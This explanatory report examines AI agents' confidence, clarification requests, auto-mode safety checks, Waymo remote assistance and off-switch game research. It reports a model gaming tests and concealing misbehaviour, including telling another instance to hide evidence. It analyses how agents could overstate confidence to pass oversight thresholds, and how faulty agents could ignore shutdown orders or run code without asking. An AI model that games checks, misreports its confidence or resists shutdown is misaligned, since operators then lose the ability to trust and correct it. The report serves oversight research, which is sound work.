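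Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

Anthropic interprets the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The rise shows at most that Claude can tell hard tasks from easy ones. An operator also needs to know which attempts at a hard task are failing, and the agents trained to report their confidence had much more difficulty identifying those than telling hard tasks from easy ones.

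The table shows the most common reasons for stopping, which are more informative than the totals. They come from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks something, or the user stops it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical details or correct Claude | 32% |
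| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops are weak evidence of whether the plan will work. An agent with a good plan may still need a password, and a choice between two approaches may be a matter of taste. Users also interrupt for reasons other than a bad plan, and at least 14% of the interruptions came from users who either had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves. Counting every interruption as an override of a bad plan would therefore exaggerate how often users found fault with the plan.

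### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

These trends are compatible if users change how they supervise. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in nine of 100 turns, and two users each notice all nine. The first is asked to approve each action, rejects four of the mistakes at the permission prompt and interrupts the other five. The second sees no prompts and has to interrupt all nine. The second user's interruption rate is 9% and the first's is 5%, even though both caught the same mistakes.

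Anthropic favours this explanation but mentions others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. People who kept using the product heavily may also have supervised differently from the start. The study tracked accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day.

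Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. These figures are encouraging because they cover outcomes as well as interventions, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded. They don't show which interventions helped, and the staff were probably using better models by December.

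Approving every action is also less practical on long tasks. Among the customers' agents, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### What has replaced permission requests

Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan makes it easier to object to the overall approach than a request to run one command does. Users may also ask for plans mainly on tasks where they expect to disagree.

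In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscriptions. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a separate classifier that reviews Claude's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requesting approval. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

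Anthropic supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm.

| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Automated check only | 800 |
| Testers only | 6 |

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that people stop reading after a while, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

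Anthropic compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who checks every action carefully.

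The automated check screens for dangerous actions, not for signs that a plan will fail. If Claude misunderstands a bug report and rewrites the wrong function, every action may be harmless, and the check should allow them all. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users therefore have fewer pauses in which to notice that it is solving the wrong problem, so checking the initial plan matters more.

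### An approval rate doesn't measure judgement

Usage logs record what users did, but not whether they were right. Suppose Claude requests permission for 1,000 commands, 30 of which are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 and a careless user who rejects 30 at random would both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careless user would catch only about one of the harmful commands on average.

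Interruptions are even harder to judge because, as with the cancelled truck deliveries, nobody sees how the work would have ended. Rerunning a sample of interrupted tasks on a copy of the project would help tell useful interruptions from unnecessary ones. Planted commands like those in Anthropic's experiment can test approvals, because the experimenter knows in advance whether each command should be approved.

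A customer's agent may also appear in the logs to act alone when an employee reviews its work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Nearly half of the customers' agent actions were in software engineering, where users can often test the result. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so experienced users there might not become as willing to let it run.

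### Driverless cars that request help

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, request help when a situation is unclear. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker can watch live video from the car's cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D model of what the car has detected. They can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits and may resolve the problem before an answer arrives.

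Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the workers who advise its cars don't monitor them continuously and that a car can reject their advice. About 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio works only if most cars don't need help at the same time. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the claim that the car is always in charge of driving doesn't rule out a human doing some of it.

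Waymo attributes some requests for help to the car's uncertainty, so an internal estimate may trigger them. Waymo doesn't say how the car computes such an estimate or what level prompts a request. In its published examples, the worker receives a question without a probability. A specific question shows the worker what to check, but not how strongly the car's evidence favours one answer.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety board, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The car had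 correctly stopped and requested help, but the worker's wrong answer led it to commit a traffic violation. The guarantee in conformal prediction assumes that the human always answers correctly. A log of only the request, the reply and the car moving off would make the exchange look successful.

Replies to agents' requests can also slow down when many requests arrive at once, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first and wait for a reply. Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm and that replies slowed down. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the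 affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

Each request may have been sensible for a single car, but the power cut caused the same uncertainty in many cars at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It has also added a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that fewer of them need to send requests.

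Outsiders can't work out how often the cars rely on remote workers, because Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose it, according to a 2026 report by Senator Markey's office. Even a published count would not show how often the cars needed the help. Waymo acknowledges in its filing that it can't always be certain a car needed assistance to continue unless an expert reviews each stop.

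## When does high confidence accompany a plan that should be stopped?

A busy operator inspects the plans with low confidence and lets the rest run, so a bad plan is most likely to run uninspected when the agent reports high confidence in it. An agent can report high confidence in a bad plan because its model of the world is wrong, its goal is wrong, its reviewer makes the same mistake, or it gains from being trusted.

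### A wrong model of the world

Suppose a flood has washed out a bridge that is still on the doughnut truck's map. In simulation the truck crosses the bridge and arrives 90% of the time, but on the real roads it has to detour past the gang and arrives 60% of the time. The table shows how the estimate changes as the software runs more simulations.

| Simulated deliveries | Estimated chance of arrival | 95% margin of error | True chance |
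|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 6 points | 60% |
| 10,000 | about 90% | 0.6 points | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | about 90% | 0.06 points | 60% |

The margin covers only chance variation between simulated runs. The 30-point error comes from the map, so every run repeats it, and extra runs narrow the margin without reducing the error.

The best remedy is to compare the forecast with real results. If only six of the first ten trucks arrive, the dispatcher has good reason to doubt the 90% forecast, because if each truck really had a 90% chance, six or fewer would arrive only about 1% of the time. FaMSeC's unfinished model-quality factor is meant for this kind of check.

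A first trip has no such record. Israelsen and colleagues point out that engineers in other fields add a safety margin to their designs to allow for uncertainty. A dispatcher who normally accepts a 70% chance could demand 95% until a few real trips have confirmed the map. That would hold back this truck. But the margin protects only against errors smaller than itself, and a bad enough map could produce a forecast of 99%.

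### Success at the wrong thing

A forecast can also be accurate about an outcome that the operator doesn't want. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, it had to decide what counted as success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a person would take, not how long the model runs.

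In some attempts the model cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

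| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks.

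A success forecast also depends on what counts as success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 as intended, passes the tests on 30 by cheating, and fails 20. If it forecasts 80% every time, it is perfectly calibrated against the tests, and an operator using the earlier 60% threshold would let it run. An operator who counts cheating as failure should expect a 50% success rate and take over. Rescaling the forecasts to match past results would not reveal the problem if every passed test was also recorded as a success.

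One remedy is to include the limits in the definition of success. If outcomes are ranked, the operator can put "passed by a disallowed method" in the lowest class, below an honest failure. This works only for violations the operator has thought of and can detect. Restricting the agent's access prevents some of the others, because an agent can't copy hidden tests it can't reach. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so operators should measure the cheating rate under their own instructions.

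### A reviewer with the same blind spot

The inspector in the earlier example caught 80% of bad plans and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. Suppose again that 60 of 100 plans are good and 40 are bad, but half of the bad plans rest on a false belief that the inspector shares. It approves all 20 of those and still catches 80% of the other 20 bad plans. The table shows how many of the approved plans succeed with one inspector and with two of the same kind.

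| | Success rate after one approval | Success rate after two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' mistakes are independent | 87% | 97% |
| Half of the bad plans rest on a shared false belief | 69% | 70% |

A second approval of a plan is useful if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but otherwise it adds almost nothing. The three coding models that predicted whether their own repairs would succeed usually agreed before starting work, and most of the predictions they agreed on were wrong.

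An agent's check on itself can fail in the same way. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, propose one for a robot that learns what a person wants from their orders:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. It counts how often its own model of the person's preferences would have led it to the action that the person ordered.
3. If the two usually match, the robot starts acting on its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying.

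In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the check improved results when the robot's model left out things the person cared about, and it did no harm when the model was complete.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass this check and still do harm. The person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats both as the same action and always performs the worse one. Because the software doesn't distinguish between them, the robot's prediction of every order counts as correct, and it passes the trial. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore the order to do so.

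A useful reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions. It could run the program instead of reading it, or ask the passenger which Friday they meant. Operators should also test reviewers on plans that the agent rated highly and that then failed. In the example, this test would show that the inspector catches only 40% of bad plans. A test with randomly planted defects might still show a catch rate of 80%, because few of those defects would involve the belief that the inspector shares with the agent.

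### An agent that gains from being trusted

Under a Brier reward, an agent does best by reporting the true probability that its plan will succeed, provided that nothing else it values depends on the report. Suppose the operator lets a plan run whenever the agent reports at least 60%, and the agent gets a bonus of 0.04 each time its plan runs. If the true probability is p, reporting 60% instead lowers the agent's expected Brier reward by (0.6 − p)². The bonus is larger than this loss when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so in that range the agent gains by overstating its confidence.

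| True chance | Brier reward lost by reporting 60% | Does overstating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 45% | 0.0225 | Yes |
| 35% | 0.0625 | No |

With these numbers, the agent reports 60% for every plan whose true chance is between 40% and 60%. Multiplying the Brier term by four narrows that range to 50–60%, but no multiple eliminates it, because when the true chance is just below the threshold, the small exaggeration needed to cross it barely increases the Brier penalty.

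An agent can have a stake in its plan going ahead even without an explicit bonus. When every attempt runs, the training method RLCR gives an honest agent an average reward of p², where p is its true chance of success. But suppose the operator takes over whenever the agent reports less than 60% confidence, and the agent then gets no reward. An agent with a 40% chance of success gets 0 for an honest report and an average of 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 for reporting 60%. Exaggerating to 60% raises the average reward for every plan with a true chance between 30% and 60%. A reward that encourages honesty in a test environment, where every attempt runs, could therefore encourage exaggeration if a developer used it to train on live work in which operators act on the reports.

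Developers can avoid this by training the confidence reports only on attempts that run regardless of the confidence the agent reports. Operators can also get the estimate from a separate predictor that isn't rewarded when the plan runs. Developers can also make the agent's reward equal to the operator's own gains and losses. With the values used earlier, a plan with a 40% chance of success is worth −2.0 if it runs and −1.0 if the operator takes over, so an agent with that reward would lose 1.0 in expected reward by overstating its confidence to pass the threshold.

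It is unclear how often current agents exaggerate for gain. Barkan and colleagues found that models' contract decisions closely matched their stated confidence, and they take this as a sign that models report their confidence reliably. If so, the inflated forecasts were sincere mistakes. But each model decided for itself whether to accept a contract and had nobody to persuade, so the experiment couldn't show what a model would say to win an operator's approval.

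METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence. A reviewer running on the same model could therefore make the same mistakes as the agent, and the agent could also try to persuade it. METR finds it reassuring that the behaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report, but warns that a later model with far fewer visible incidents might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

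### Why an uncertain agent would accept an override

An operator who spots one of these problems still has to stop the agent, and an agent with enough freedom to act might prevent that. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch working. The agent aims only to produce the best outcome for a person, but it is uncertain what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either approve it or switch the agent off.

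*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves only if the booking has positive value to her. This happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice refuses the bookings that would harm her.

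A more confident assistant might put the value between −10 and 90. It still gains by asking, but much less. The last row of the table shows how high the probability of a wrong answer from Alice can go before asking stops being worthwhile, assuming that probability is fixed.

| | Unsure assistant | Confident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice wants the booking | 60% | 90% |
| Value of booking without asking | 10 | 40 |
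| Value of asking first | 18 | 40.5 |
| Gain from asking | 8 | 0.5 |
| Highest error rate at which asking still pays | 31% | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad. They then allow for a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and find the same pattern as in the table. An agent that is surer of itself has less reason to defer to a fallible person. This can be sensible. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

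Overconfidence is doubly dangerous because the error that makes a bad plan look good also weakens the agent's reason to let anyone stop it. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces how useful the agent can be, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

Neth adds that even a well-informed agent may not want to ask. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information that could mislead it, and one with a poor connection may mishear "yes" as "no". With the confident assistant's numbers, mishearing one answer in fifty would be enough to make asking the worse choice. Neth also cautions that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value, so the game describes incentives an agent might have rather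 than a calculation today's agents are known to perform.

### When the error affects the off switch

Carey objects that the agent may not be uncertain about the thing it has got wrong. In his main example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 points or 54.

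The faulty agent is still unsure what the person wants, but the risky action looks better to it either way, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. Its confidence in the choice would be 100%. The disaster happens in 5% of cases (10% × 50%), which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Nobody can earn more than 2 points, so the average result is negative. Adding a shutdown command that the agent is free to ignore doesn't help, because the agent interprets the command with the same faulty values.

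The result changes if the agent must shut down on command, whatever it believes. The person can order the safe action and then shut the agent down if it disobeys. A working agent scores 1 point and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9.

Even this fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down would make a healthy agent shut itself down too. Compensating it for exactly the reward it expects to lose makes it indifferent to the switch once it reaches that situation, so even a small benefit from avoiding the situation is enough to make the agent avoid it. Carey recommends combining a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

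### How much obedience is enough?

Before Carey, Milli and colleagues argued that agents should not always obey. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of that person's preferences can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

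The proof depends on the model being accurate. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model also included irrelevant things was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They advise designers to include too many possibilities rather than too few, and to favour obedience for now. This helps only if the true possibility is among those included, and the model of Carey's faulty agent leaves out the possibility that the risky action could lose 50 points.

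*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) defends a middle position. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. In commentary on the work, one of the researchers replies to Carey that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. The researcher adds that an assistant that requested approval before picking up each mug would be useless, so it should ask only when it is unsure. This argument depends on the agent's uncertainty being calibrated, which tests of current agents on their own work give little reason to expect.

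Freedman and Gleave also argue that an agent's disobedience is often less harmful than it sounds. In their example, an agent has 100 rounds to help a person and proposes an action worth −1. When the person tells it to shut down, the agent drops the action but stays on, because it may find something better to do in the other 99 rounds. If the person can say "wait" as well as "shut down", the agent has no reason to ignore a real shutdown order.

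An agent may also not defer because it and the person know different things, even when both reason perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

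| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "shall I run it?", the user does best by approving only on the new version, which earns 1 point on average. The agent can earn 1.75 points by running the old-version code without asking and requesting approval only for the new-version code. An agent whose only goal is to help this user will therefore sometimes run code without asking.

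Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can leave every decision to the user if it can first pass on everything it has observed. Here the agent would only have to say which version the code works with. The user would then run the code only when the versions matched, and would average 2 points. A confidence report could not replace that message, because the agent would report a 50% chance of compatibility whichever version the code was for.
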